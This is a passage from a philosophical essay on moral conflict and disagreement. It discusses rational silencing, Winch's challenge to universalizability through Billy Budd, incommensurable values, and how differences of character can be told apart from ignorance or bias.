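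Being tempted to do something and seeing a good reason to do it can each occur without the other. Anna may have lain awake because she badly wanted to protect her friend, even though she was convinced she had no good reason to. *Complex Harmony* (Schuster, 2020) describes the reverse. Veronica has to judge an art competition that her daughter Daria has entered. Daria struggles with her self-esteem, and her work isn't good enough to win a prize. Veronica judges fairly and is never tempted to cheat, but she feels conflicted because being fair means hurting her child. Another mother, Connie, also judges fairly in the same position, but she has to fight the temptation to cheat.

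Veronica is a problem for McDowell's argument about the soldier because he assumed that anyone who counts something as a reason will feel drawn to act on it. Schuster replies that someone who values her health can order dessert without feeling drawn to every healthy dish on the menu. To value something, she must be ready to act for its sake in some circumstances, but she need not feel drawn to it in all of them. If that is right, Veronica can differ in kind from Connie and still see a reason to spare her daughter.

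Haug thinks this position is unstable. In an example from Marcia Baron, a man at the scene of an accident must leave his wife in pain, though not in danger, to save a stranger who will otherwise die. If the man is right to be distressed about his wife, he will almost certainly want to go to her, because distress normally moves people to remove its cause. A loving husband could hardly suspend that tendency for one emergency. Haug concludes that anyone who rejects rational silencing should accept that virtue and self-control differ at most in degree. *The continence of virtue* (Scarre, 2013) similarly describes virtue as continence that has matured through practice. Haug's argument is persuasive about the husband but less so about Veronica, who could want very much to comfort her daughter without wanting to rig a competition.

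### Does virtue cost nothing?

Many philosophers find silencing unbelievable. Simon Blackburn complained that it would take a "god-like nature" to feel no temptation. McDowell can accept that few people are like this, since he says that he is describing genuine virtue and that the best we usually meet is mixed with self-control. Baxley's objection is harder to answer. She argues that McDowell has chosen the wrong ideal for human beings, who rightly care about many things that can conflict. A loyal son who turns down an attractive job to look after a sick parent has made the right choice, but he has also lost something and is entitled to be sad about it. McDowell denies that giving up something for the sake of virtue can be a genuine loss.

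Seidman argues that "the lesser of two losses is still a loss", using the example of a shopkeeper who can save the business his family depends on only by acting dishonestly. Staying honest spares him a worse loss, but he still loses a business he has long struggled to keep going. His struggle would make no sense if losing it honestly were no loss to him, and it would be strange if the business stopped mattering to him the moment he ran out of honest options.

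Denise Vigani defends McDowell against these charges in *Virtuous Construal* (2019), arguing that silencing is narrower than his critics suppose. It occurs only where virtue clearly requires something, and only in a person's reasoning about what to do. So the shopkeeper can grieve for his business, and losing it can make his life worse in some ways, but saving it is no reason for him to cheat.

Vigani also tries to make silencing psychologically believable by explaining it through how a person *construes*, or interprets, a situation. Suppose a man in the street drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. One woman behind him sees only an occasion to give it back, while another sees only a chance to be a hundred dollars richer. If we suggested to either that she do what the other did, she would probably ask why she would ever do that. The first woman knows how much the bill is worth and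 that nobody is watching, but she doesn't treat either fact as bearing on what she should do. A continent person would also return the money, but would notice how easily she could pocket it and feel the attraction of doing so. Wu's *Attunement and Reason* gives a related account based on attention, comparing a person who is ready to attend to moral reasons with a doctor whose training makes her ready to pick out signs of disease.

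These explanations make silencing look fairly ordinary. A teacher who sees a pupil choking does not consider that helping him will interrupt the lesson. But the explanations also imply that silencing does not require virtue, since the woman who pockets the money has no more inner conflict than the woman who returns it. Vigani accepts this when she suggests that silencing may not be exclusive to virtuous people.

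Haug thinks the defence contradicts itself. The shopkeeper's grief is justified only if the business still had genuine value when he gave it up. But for virtue to silence the business completely, Haug argues, virtue must be the only thing of genuine value in that situation.

In *Virtue and Continence*, Liberti (2022) tries to help Vigani by explaining how something can be valuable and silenced at once. Her example is Giorgio Ambrosoli, an Italian lawyer who uncovered the fraud of the banker Michele Sindona, kept working despite explicit threats, and was murdered in 1979. Liberti imagines a virtuous lawyer in his position who loves his family as much as anyone does. Because he could protect them only by giving in to corruption, his love does not move him to give in. He may bitterly regret the circumstances, but he doesn't regret having pursued the case. He may deliberate about how to avoid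 corruption but, unlike a continent lawyer, not about whether to avoid it.

Liberti borrows Jonathan Dancy's idea that a thing can keep its usual value yet contribute nothing to the case for an action in a particular context. This partly answers Haug's objection, since the lawyer's family can matter as much as ever without counting in favour of corruption. But Liberti explains the lawyer's lack of a reason to give in as a lack of motivation, which supports Seidman's claim about temptation but does not answer his doubt about reasons. It seems more accurate to say that the danger to his children gave the lawyer a serious reason to stop, and that he rightly refused to act on it. Liberti concedes that the case is harder than one in which only the lawyer's own life is at stake, because a person has moral duties to his family.

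Rational silencing is most plausible when the opposing consideration is trivial or shabby, such as the chance to keep a stranger's money. It is much less plausible when a good person would care about what she gave up. A good person would care about Anna's friendship, so Anna cannot rely on silencing in general to show that she was right. She needs an argument about what friends owe each other.

### When good character reveals a conflict

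In the examples so far, the person who sees no conflict has been morally better than the one who does, or at least no worse. Some philosophers argue that good character can also lead someone to see conflicts that a less morally sensitive person misses.

In *Moral Cacophony*, Stohr (2003) argues against what she calls the harmony thesis, the view that a virtuous person's feelings agree with her judgement about what to do, so that she finds acting well easy and pleasant. Her main example is the owner of a small company who must dismiss several employees she is very fond of to save the business and everyone else's job. The owner is right to dismiss them, but if she did it cheerfully, she would have failed to grasp what she was doing to them. Stohr therefore proposes that a virtuous person's feelings should fit her correct judgements about what is valuable. The owner's pain fits the value of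 what her employees are losing, and counts in her favour.

Schuster makes a similar point with Consuela, who has the same task as Veronica and Connie. She puts her concern for her daughter out of her mind while she judges the competition, so she is fair without inner conflict. Schuster doesn't think badly of her, but he thinks it would have been better to stay aware of the concern throughout. He disagrees with Stohr about motivation. Stohr thinks that a good mother could feel moved to act when she thinks of the action as protecting her daughter, even though she has no desire to do wrong. Schuster replies that Veronica must see that protecting her daughter and cheating are the same action here, and that a good person would not be drawn to cheating to spare her child's feelings. They agree that Veronica should not find it easy to disappoint her daughter.

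Bernard Williams explained why some of this discomfort may reflect more than sadness. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), he argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If someone finds that two of her beliefs cannot both be true, deciding that one is true gives her grounds to drop the other. But if she acts on one of two conflicting desires, the other may survive as regret for what she missed. Williams thought an obligation could survive in the same way, so that a person could believe she had acted for the best and still regret what she had not done. Philosophers call what survives a *moral remainder*. Williams objected to theories that eliminate the losing obligation, because they can explain this regret only as confusion. He thought decent people tend to feel it, and that we should not imagine an admirable person as very different from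 a decent one.

Anna can be sorry for the man without seeing a conflict, so regret alone is weak evidence that a claim has survived. Whether it has survived depends on whether something is still owed. If Ben believes he owes his friend an explanation, he takes the claim of friendship to have survived his decision. Anna believes she owes the man nothing for having mentioned the check. On Williams's view, she could be missing something, even though she and Ben wrote the same letter.

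### Clarity, blindness, sensitivity and temptation

McDowell and Stohr need not disagree about every case, because some cases involve a real moral conflict and others don't. Whether a conflict exists is a separate question from whether a person sees one, so there are four possibilities.

| | The person sees a conflict | The person sees no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a real conflict** | *Sensitivity*: the owner who is pained by having to dismiss good employees | *Blindness*: an owner who dismisses them as if she were cancelling a subscription |
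| **There is no real conflict** | *Temptation or misplaced scruple*: someone who returns the dropped money but thinks she had some right to it | *Clarity*: someone who returns it without a second thought |

Someone can see no conflict because she understands the situation or because she has overlooked part of it, and she may feel calm and certain in either case. Seeing a conflict doesn't show that she understands the situation either. A person tempted to keep money that isn't hers rarely describes herself as tempted, and may well say that she has a duty to her family to keep it. An over-scrupulous person may feel torn without being tempted, because she believes she has an obligation that she does not have.

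Which cell of the table each of the three managers falls in depends on whether friendship gives the manager some reason to leave out the missed check. If it does, Ben and Carla are sensitive to that reason and Anna is blind to it. If it doesn't, Anna sees clearly, and the other two are either tempted or mistaken about what loyalty demands. Their states of mind could be the same in both cases, so studying the managers alone couldn't settle which row is right, although it could reveal a good deal about how each came to their view.

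To find out whether Anna is clear-sighted or blind to the conflict, we could ask her about the considerations she didn't weigh. A clear-sighted person in McDowell's sense has taken in the whole situation, so Anna should be able to describe the friendship and the dying parent and explain why neither counts here. Her view should also change if the facts were different. If the missed check had been a late timesheet, honesty would hardly require her to mention it, and we would expect her to start thinking about her friend. If she would mention the timesheet just as promptly, she probably hasn't been seeing the friendship at all.

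We could also look at whether she helps the man in other ways. Haug notes that even McDowell expects a virtuous person to pursue the things she gave up whenever she can do so without acting wrongly. If Anna values her friend, she might help him look for a job where the lapse would matter less. It becomes harder to believe that she ever felt the claims of friendship if she does nothing.

Anna's failure to notice something reflects worse on her the harder it was to miss. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, argue that ignoring a vivid need reveals a greater lack of benevolence than ignoring one that is not vivid, which is partly why it seems worse to walk past a drowning child than to give nothing to famine relief. If the man had just told Anna, in tears, that his parent had died, her failure to think of it would reflect worse on her than if she had read about it in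 an old file.

Different questions would help with Ben and Carla. We could again test for self-interest by asking whether Carla's sense of loyalty weakens whenever a friend can do nothing for her in return. If it does, temptation is a likely explanation. We could also ask whether a good person would have Carla's concern. Schuster contrasts Veronica with Connor, who is bored with his settled relationship and daydreams about the thrill of an affair. Neither is moved to act wrongly, but any good parent would share Veronica's concern, while Connor would be a better partner without his. Loyalty to a friend in trouble is clearly more like Veronica's concern.

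Finding out what they regret also helps. On Liberti's account, a fully virtuous person may wish that the circumstances had been different, but not that she had acted differently. Regret should count for less than the other evidence, because a person may rightly regret an action that was wrong. If Ben comes to wish that he had left the check out, he may have given in to temptation in retrospect, or he may have realized that Carla was right.

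Even with all this evidence, someone would have to argue about whether friendship counts in favour of leaving the check out of the letter. That argument would concern the letter and the people it affects, for example whether the new employer is relying on the manager to report such lapses, and whether a friend may reasonably expect discretion about a mistake he made in the worst week of his life. Anna could not settle it by appealing to her own virtue. McDowell thought ethical reality is immensely difficult to see clearly, and that anyone who knows how selfish fantasy distorts vision will hesitate to assume that she has got things right.

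## Can two people weigh the same considerations differently and both be right?

Ben and Carla agree that honesty is a reason to mention the missed check and that loyalty is a reason to leave it out, but they disagree about which matters more. Suppose they agree about how serious the lapse was and how close the friendship is, and so both score honesty at 6 and loyalty at 5. Ben counts a point of loyalty the same as a point of honesty, so he favors mentioning the check, by 6 to 5. Carla multiplies loyalty by 1.5, so she favors leaving it out, by 7.5 to 6. Any multiplier above 1.2 would lead to her verdict. If there is one correct multiplier, at least one of them has it wrong.

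There is a simple argument that their verdicts can't both be right. If it is right for Carla to leave out the check, it should be right for anyone else in the same position, including Ben. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, held that someone who judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are similar in the important respects. Philosophers call a judgement with this commitment *universalizable*. The commitment stops people from making exceptions for themselves. A driver who thinks he may park in the ambulance bay must accept that other drivers in his situation may park there too. *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) says a closely related principle, that we should treat like cases alike, is so appealing that it is almost a platitude, but notes that some recent challenges to it do not depend on general scepticism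 about morality.

### Captain Vere's decision

Peter Winch challenged Sidgwick's principle in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965), using Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Billy is a young sailor on a British warship in 1797, shortly after mutinies in the fleet. Claggart, the ship's master-at-arms, hates him and falsely accuses him of plotting a mutiny. Billy's stammer keeps him from answering, so he hits Claggart, who dies. Captain Vere believes Billy is innocent before God, but naval law punishes the blow with death, and Vere fears leniency would encourage another mutiny. He persuades a court of his officers to convict, and Billy is hanged the next morning.

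Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and concluded that he would have found it morally impossible to condemn Billy. He did not claim to have noticed anything that Vere had missed. Vere felt the force of Billy's innocence, and Winch accepted that military duty made a serious claim on a captain. But Winch would have found that innocence too powerful to override. He still thought that Vere had done what was right for Vere.

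If Sidgwick's principle covered this case, Winch would have to say either that Vere acted wrongly or that Winch himself would have been wrong to refuse. He saw no reason to say either. If one person says that an act is right for him to do, and another in a relevantly similar situation says that it is wrong for her to do, Winch wrote that "it can be that both are correct" (quoted in Alan Thomas, *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, 1997). On Winch's account they do not contradict each other, because neither is saying what everyone should do. When Vere decides, he finds out what he in particular has to do, and so learns something about himself, although he can express it only in moral terms.

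Winch denied in the same passage that believing an act is right for you makes it right, though his view can sound like that. A person can therefore be wrong about what is right for him. If Vere had convicted Billy to impress the Admiralty, he could not have defended himself by saying that it was right for him. Carla might likewise insist that loyalty required her silence, then later realize that she had only been dreading an awkward phone call.

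Winch's denial, however, raises the difficult question of what makes Vere's verdict correct. Vere's belief does not make it correct, and the facts and considerations are the same for him as for Winch. Winch seems to answer that the decision expresses Vere's character, but this can't be the whole answer, because a cruel captain's decision would express his character too.

Winch said more about character in a later essay, "Moral Integrity" (1968). Hertzberg explains in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement* that Winch objected to the idea that people first confront a situation and then bring reasons to bear on it. He thought that what a person can recognize as a reason already depends on how he sees the situation, and said that "the agent is his perspective". He did not think that people choose their perspectives, and he criticized Sartre for missing this.

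Late in life, Winch became uneasy about describing moral differences as differences of perspective, because he thought this downplayed the conflict between people with different outlooks. Hertzberg replies that the word need not imply this. Winch's worry does apply to Ben and Carla, though. One of their letters mentions the missed check and the other does not, so the letters cannot be combined the way descriptions of a house from the front and the back could be.

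Winch also did not think that people who respond differently are always both right. In an essay on the parable of the Good Samaritan, he pointed out that the priest and the Levite, who walk past the injured man, would not have denied that he was a human being in distress. Hertzberg adds that they might well have ticked "agree completely" on a questionnaire about helping such people. But only the Samaritan recognized that he had to help. It would be perverse to say that walking past was right for the priest. One difference between the priest and Vere is that Vere considered everything that counted against his decision and suffered over it, whereas the priest never thought of the man as someone who needed his help.

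### Does the example refute the principle?

Lilian Alweiss thinks that Winch's examples support moral theory. She argues in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) that people face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to provide an answer, so the examples do not show that moral problems have a force independent of theory. She also holds that Vere faces no moral dilemma, because the clash is between a moral duty and a political one. According to Language Goes on Holiday's *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019), Lynette Reid counters that the dilemma is moral, or at least normative, in a way that does not undermine Winch's argument. Reid seems right, because Vere has sworn an oath and believes that lives depend on discipline, so his political duty also weighs on his conscience.

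Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, sets out the Kantian objection that a moral judgement is correct only if it is correct for every rational agent. On this view, "Budd ought to be hanged" and "Budd ought not to be hanged" cannot both be correct. Vere himself thinks that anyone in his position should convict, and once he has decided, he no longer faces a dilemma.

The two sentences about Budd do contradict each other, but they are about what should happen to Budd, whereas Winch was comparing what Vere had to do with what Winch himself could have done. Insisting that the second comparison must follow from the first assumes the principle Winch was questioning. The point about Vere's own opinion is fair to the story, since Vere argues with his officers as if they ought to agree with him. Still, he could be right that he had to convict and wrong that every captain would have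 to. Reaching a decision also doesn't show that there was no dilemma, because someone in a dilemma still has to do something.

Alweiss's appeal to theory is stronger if we have a theory that settles the case. If the correct moral theory required managers to report every safety lapse, Carla would be wrong. But someone would have to defend that theory, and a good theory might leave the choice open. Even Kant, who was strict about exceptions, thought that the duty to help others lets people choose, to some extent, whom to help and how much.

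Chris Bessemans offers a way to keep the principle and still accept much of what Winch said about Vere. In *Universalizability in Moral Judgments* (2012), he follows the philosopher Aurel Kolnai in arguing that relevant facts about the agent can be part of a universal judgement. A bystander can then say that someone acted rightly even though the bystander would have acted differently. Ability is clearly one such fact. A strong swimmer should jump in after a drowning child, while someone who can't swim should throw a rope, and each can accept that anyone with the same abilities should do the same.

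Character is harder to include. We could say that anyone with Vere's character and responsibilities may convict, and that anyone with Winch's character must refuse. These are universal judgements, but if a person's final decision is the only evidence of the relevant character, no example could conflict with them. The cruel captain could also defend himself by saying that anyone as cruel as he is may hang the boy. To avoid this, Bessemans needs a way to decide which traits are relevant. A trait can't be relevant just because it affects what people decide, since cowardice can make a soldier run away without making it right for him to do so.

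If Bessemans can meet that demand, we can keep both universalizability and the part of Winch's view that matters to Ben and Carla. They could both be right because one has a relevant trait that the other lacks. Universalizability would only require each of them to accept that anyone else with that trait should write the same letter.

Winch's critics and defenders also disagree partly because he was unclear about what he meant by "right". *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends his argument but finds his use of moral rightness ambiguous. "Vere did the right thing" could mean that the reasons favoured convicting Billy over every alternative, that convicting him was permissible, or that Vere decided as a serious and honest man should, whatever we think of the result. In the last sense Vere and Winch could easily both be right, since two honest judges can reach different verdicts.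 In the first sense they could both be right only if the balance of reasons depends on who is acting.

### When the values leave the choice open

David Wiggins tried to explain how that balance could differ without anyone being mistaken about values. As Thomas describes Wiggins's view, judging that an act is cruel or loyal is an evaluation, which is true or false. Deciding what to do is a practical matter, and the true evaluations may not determine the answer. There are many values and no common measure for them. Wiggins compared practical reasoning to mathematics, on the view that mathematicians partly discover and partly construct their results. Vere and Winch could therefore agree about every value in the case but emphasize different ones and reach different verdicts. In terms of the reference, the scores of 6 and 5 would be matters of fact, but nothing would determine the multiplier.

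Samuel Guttenplan objected that having many values does not rule out a single best verdict. If it can be a fact that the letter would be dishonest and a fact that it would be loyal, then presumably it can also be a fact that the dishonesty matters more. Thomas is persuaded by this, and Wiggins soon changed his mind about whether practical judgements could be plainly true. Wiggins was also less charitable to Vere than Winch was, complaining that Winch had overlooked Melville's suggestion that war makes men like Vere dangerously mad. If Vere's judgement was that disturbed, his verdict may simply have been a mistake.

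Guttenplan's objection depends on the meaning of *incommensurable*. In the usual sense, values are incommensurable when no common unit measures them both, but they can sometimes still be ranked. Nobody has a unit for measuring both a child's life and a lunch appointment, but we know which matters more. Ben and Carla can therefore both be right only if neither honesty nor loyalty outweighs the other in this case, and the fact that they are different kinds of thing isn't enough to show that.

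In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse argues that two virtuous people facing an irresolvable dilemma may do different things and both act well. She calls a dilemma *irresolvable* when there are no moral grounds for favouring one option over the other. Her example is a person whose mother is unconscious and whose doctors can either keep her alive for another year or stop treatment now. But someone who stopped the treatment because he was bored with hospital visits would not be acting well, even if his sister could rightly have made the same choice.

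Saying that neither option is better differs from saying that they are equally good. If the two options were equal, a slight improvement in one should settle the matter. Suppose the hospital offers to move the mother to a quieter room if treatment continues. Her daughter may reasonably find that this doesn't help her decide. If so, the options were not equal before the offer. Philosophers who use this test, such as Joseph Raz, conclude that sometimes neither option is better and they are not equal either. A sceptic can reply that the daughter doesn't know which option is better, just as someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher won't be helped by learning that one has a new cairn on top. This is a good reply, and the test alone can't show whether Raz or the sceptic is right.

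Hursthouse's view is easy to reconcile with Sidgwick's principle, since it allows anyone in the daughter's position to make either choice. It also suggests a modest role for character. An unusually hopeful person might continue the treatment, a person with a particular horror of prolonged dying might stop it, and neither need be mistaken.

However, if two choices are both permissible, it doesn't follow that two opposed opinions are both correct. If Ben and Carla each think either letter would be acceptable, they have different preferences but no moral disagreement. If Ben thinks Carla's letter would be wrong, and both letters are in fact acceptable, he is mistaken about hers, even though he may send his own with a clear conscience. Hursthouse's view therefore supports the claim that both managers could act well, but it gives less support to the claim that both could be right in what they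 disagree about. The view also doesn't fit Winch's description of himself, since he did not think that condemning Billy was one of two options open to him.

### Does it matter who is acting?

Thomas wants to maintain both that values are the same for everyone and that Vere and Winch can both be right. He does this by making reasons depend on the agent's position. He takes the idea from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued that Othello's murder of Desdemona is worse from Othello's point of view than from a spectator's, because Othello is responsible for it. Thomas thinks the murder is equally bad from everyone's point of view, but that Othello had a special reason not to commit it, because he would be the one doing it. He cites Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that even if a lie is going to come into the world, it should not come through me.

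On this account, someone who would perform an act can have reasons that an onlooker lacks, so the two can reach different verdicts about what to do while agreeing about all the values. Anybody in the first person's position would have the same reasons. Thomas insists on this because he wants moral reasons to be impartial. He rejects Winch's idea that Vere's character helps determine what Vere has reason to do. Character may affect whether Vere can recognize the reason, and we may admire or criticize him for his character, but Thomas thinks it is a mistake to derive what someone ought to do from the psychology that led him to do it.

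This plausibly explains why a person might refuse to do something that she would not try very hard to prevent, but it doesn't explain the disagreement that Winch described. Winch imagined being the captain, with the same decision to make as Vere, and still found that he could not convict. Both men are then in the position of the person acting, so on Thomas's theory they have the same reason. The same is true of Ben and Carla, who each say what they would write as the manager. If Thomas is right about reasons, their different characters could explain why they disagree but could not make them both right.

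Craig Taylor, by contrast, puts character at the centre of his defence of Winch. He argues that what is right for someone may depend on what is morally possible for her. She may be unable to do something because of moral ideas that go deep in her character, which Taylor calls a *moral incapacity*. This differs from a psychological incapacity such as a phobia. Someone with a fear of heights can't climb a mast, but she may wish that she could, and her fear has no bearing on whether climbing it would be wrong. A moral incapacity also differs from a firm personal commitment. Taylor imagines someone who turns down a job reviewing luxury resorts because he cannot give up his healthy way of life. A friend could sensibly tell him that he thinks too much about health. Taylor suggests that telling Winch he thought too much about innocence would be more like a tasteless joke.

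Taylor also argues that this does not make moral judgement merely subjective. Using James Joyce's story "The Dead", he suggests that we can sometimes accept a judgement as right for another person because we recognize that it rests on values that we, being who we are, could never understand in quite the same way. He explains more clearly than Winch did how "right for her" could mean something other than "she thinks it is right".

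A moral incapacity can be a defect. Someone brought up in a segregated town might find it unthinkable to sit down to eat with a black colleague, and explain this by moral ideas about decency that went deep in his character. His incapacity would not make it right for him to refuse. An incapacity can also be better than a person's opinions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds he can't. We admire Huck's incapacity and condemn the other man's because of our view about how people should treat each other, which we could not get from either incapacity.

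Taylor's account is most useful when we already think that the incapacity responds to something of real value, as Winch's did. Even then, it does more to explain why Winch could not convict Billy than why Vere was right to. Perhaps every captain should have refused, and Vere's ability to convict was his failing. Or perhaps every captain should have convicted, and Winch would have been a good man unsuited to being a captain. Winch's conclusion will attract someone who finds both possibilities implausible, but the incapacity alone doesn't rule out either.

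Most disagreements are also less dramatic. Carla would not find it impossible to write the sentence about the missed check, though she would feel that she had let down a friend and might feel bad about it for some time.

### What would make a weight mistaken?

Carla's multiplier of 1.5 could be a mistake even if there is no single correct multiplier. She may be giving loyalty extra weight because this friendship is close, which would count the closeness twice, since the score of 5 already reflects it. Or she may use 1.5 only for her own friends. If she would be furious at a stranger who left out the same lapse to protect his friend, she does not really think loyalty matters this much. She might also have no real sense of what safety checks are for. If she spent a day with someone injured after a missed check, she might decide that 1.5 was far too high, without learning any fact she could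 not have stated before.

Ben needs to answer similar questions. His multiplier of 1 isn't neutral, because it depends on the scale they chose. If they had scored loyalty out of 20 instead of 10, its score would have doubled to 10, and Ben would have needed a multiplier of 0.5 to reach the same verdict. Weighing the two considerations "equally" means nothing until someone says how much loyalty is worth a given amount of honesty, which is what Ben and Carla disagree about. Ben may have settled on his figure because he has rarely depended on a friend's discretion and doesn't know what it is worth.

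If neither is making a mistake of this kind, whether both can be right depends on how precisely morality fixes the multiplier. Suppose any figure from 0.9 to 1.6 is reasonable. Both managers' figures fall within that range, and since the verdict changes at 1.2, either letter is acceptable. If only figures from 1.3 to 1.6 are reasonable, Ben is wrong. Two other people could still reasonably use 1.3 and 1.6, disagreeing slightly about the importance of loyalty but both leaving out the check. If exactly one figure is correct, at most one of Ben and Carla has it. We can't tell from these numbers which of the three possibilities is true.

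The arithmetic also makes the problem look simpler than it is. It assumes that honesty and loyalty have a common unit, which Wiggins denied. It also assumes that each consideration contributes a fixed amount, but considerations can affect each other. If the man had asked the manager to cover up the lapse, his request might weaken the claim of loyalty, because friends should not ask for such things. In a case of silencing, a consideration that is normally important would contribute nothing. And the arithmetic compares only the two letters that Ben and Carla thought of. Carla might be willing to sign a third letter that mentioned the missed check and explained that the man's parent was dying that week.

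Describing Carla's decision with numbers may also put events in the wrong order. She probably thought about the letter, found that she was unwilling to include the lapse, and could only afterwards be described as someone who gives loyalty a good deal of weight, rather than consulting a multiplier and then choosing a letter. Winch's remark that people find out something about themselves in deciding seems true of cases like hers. But if we know her multiplier only from her decision, we cannot also use it to justify the decision.

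### One's own act and everyone's

Carla could conclude "I have to leave it out" without concluding "any manager should leave it out", because the first is a verdict only about her own act. Winch's argument is most convincing when people keep to verdicts of that kind. Carla can say that she could not live with having written Ben's letter, and Ben can say the same about hers, without contradicting each other.

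It is hard to keep to the first kind for long. Suppose a third manager, Dan, has to write a similar letter and asks Carla for advice. If she tells him what she would do, he may reasonably reply that he wants to know what *he* should do. She might ask him how he would feel about the friendship afterwards, and whether he could look the new employer in the eye. That would help him reach his own verdict, much as Winch would want. But if she tells him leaving it out is the right thing to do, she has made a claim about his case too, and Ben can disagree with it.

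The verdicts also differ in who could be satisfied with them. If the man misses another check and a colleague is hurt, the colleague may ask Carla why nobody warned the employer. Carla could explain why she thought the employer didn't need to know about that one lapse in such a week, and the colleague might accept or reject her explanation. But if Carla said only that leaving it out had been right for her, the colleague would have every reason to be dissatisfied.

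## How can a difference of character be told apart from ignorance or bad reasoning?

Ben may think Carla would mention the missed check if she knew more about safety. Carla may think Ben is covering himself in case something goes wrong. Each attributes the disagreement to a fault in the other, not to a lasting difference of character. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths have collected many explanations of this sort, because they need to explain why people so often disagree about those truths. Anyone who thinks character explains a disagreement has to address these explanations first.

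If a factor is keeping two people in disagreement, removing it should bring their views closer together. The table lists six explanations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, and we have added what we should expect to see if each is right.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral ignorance | Give both people the same facts | They agree once they hold the same factual beliefs |
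| Differing circumstances | Ask both about exactly the same situation | They turn out not to disagree |
| Self-interest | Take away what one of them stands to gain | That person's verdict changes |
| Bias | Alter an irrelevant detail, such as the man's accent | The verdict changes although nothing important has |
| Poor imagination | Introduce them to someone the decision affects | A neglected consideration gains weight |
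| Too little reflection | Have them compare the verdict with their other judgements | They revise one or the other, and their verdicts converge |

People in different circumstances can seem to disagree when they don't. For example, people in one society may accept polygamy while people in another reject it. If each group is judging only for its own conditions, both may be applying the same principle.

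If character explains the disagreement, the disagreement should survive all six changes. But these predictions are rough. A man who opposed a new road because it would have passed his house may still oppose it after he moves, because he has repeated his arguments so often that he now believes them. Character can also keep someone ignorant. Suppose Carla never asked what the new job involved because she dislikes prying. Telling her might end the disagreement, but her character would still partly explain it.

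A factor also has to affect the two people differently to explain their disagreement. Smyth points out that someone who blames moral disagreement on distortions that affect everybody also gives a reason to doubt his own moral beliefs. To explain Carla's view by self-interest, Ben needs some evidence that it affects her more than him, not just that people are often self-interested.

### How much does non-moral ignorance explain?

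Richard Boyd, a moral realist, predicted that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement about the moral issues of ordinary life. Smyth thinks that attempts to explain moral disagreement by non-moral disagreement almost always fail for the disagreements that should worry a realist most, such as those over slavery and human equality.

One of his reasons is that disagreements that seem factual are often moral. People on both sides of the abortion debate may agree that it is wrong to kill a person and disagree about whether a fetus is a person. But people tend to apply the word "person" to whatever they already think deserves protection. Smyth argues that "human" has often been used in the same way. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He can't have thought that Jewish people lacked ordinary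 intelligence, since he was addressing them and reproaching them for their beliefs. He complained that they denied that Jesus was the son of God, which they did. His mistake was about the moral standing of people who deny this, and no further fact about them would have corrected it.

Smyth also argues that people often find factual reasons for moral views they already hold. Someone who says we ought to exterminate cockroaches may explain that they spread disease. If we convinced him that they don't, he would probably still want to exterminate them, because he finds them disgusting. Smyth thinks the debate over the death penalty is similar. People argue about whether executions deter murder, but he asks readers whether they would change sides if their opponents were right about that. He expects most would not, since much of the support for the death penalty comes from a desire for retribution,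 and much of the opposition probably comes from compassion.

A false belief can fit a moral view without explaining it. Ralph Wedgwood attributes Aristotle's defence of slavery to his belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their interests. Smyth objects that Wedgwood offers no evidence for this explanation. Aristotle may have found the belief easy to accept because he already approved of slavery.

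To show how much this could matter, Smyth supposes that intuition produces 75 per cent of moral beliefs and factual belief produces the rest. Intuition would then lie behind both sides in about 56 per cent of disagreements (0.75 × 0.75), and factual belief behind both sides in about 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.25). In the remaining 38 per cent or so, one side would rest on intuition and the other on factual belief, and Smyth says only that correcting the facts will sometimes help in these cases.

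Smyth assumes the figure of 75 per cent for illustration, though he considers it conservative. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work he relies on, claims that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgements. The multiplication is a more serious problem, because it treats the two people's beliefs as having independent causes, which is unlikely when they are arguing about the same subject. If questions about speed limits lead most people to think about accident figures, both people's views will come from factual beliefs in much more than 6 per cent of those disagreements.

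Factual beliefs can also help to cause intuitions. The man who hates cockroaches may have learned his disgust as a child from parents who worried about disease. If the parents were wrong, ignorance helped to cause his view, even though correcting the mistake now wouldn't change it. So Smyth is probably right that supplying information would settle fewer disagreements than Boyd expected, but ignorance may still have helped to cause the disagreements that information wouldn't settle.

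### Disagreements that seem to survive correction

In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, looking for a moral difference that factual beliefs could not explain. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes without differing in the relevant non-moral beliefs. In his best-known example, Hopi children sometimes kept a bird on a string and played with it so roughly that it soon died, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but did not find one.

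Michele Moody-Adams criticized Brandt's conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She doubted that an outsider could show that two groups understood an action the same way and differed only in how they judged it. She also emphasized, as Smyth notes, that cultures are not unified and do not have clear boundaries. Smyth replies that a sceptic about moral knowledge needs only disagreement between human beings, whether or not it follows cultural lines. That is fair, but Moody-Adams's point still matters for the study of character. If some Hopi adults privately disliked what the children did to the birds, a report on "Hopi attitudes" would leave out the differences that character might explain.

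The research on honour in the American South, described at the start, provides more detailed evidence. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues reported three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan. They counted a student as Southern if he had lived in the South for at least six years. A man working for the experimenters bumped into some students as they walked down a corridor and called each of them an "asshole". A control group walked down the corridor undisturbed.

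In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged that 65 per cent of the insulted Northerners were more amused than angry, and that 85 per cent of the insulted Southerners were at least as angry as they were amused. The students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man tries to kiss a woman in front of her fiancé. In the second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers took saliva samples before and after the insult to measure cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance.

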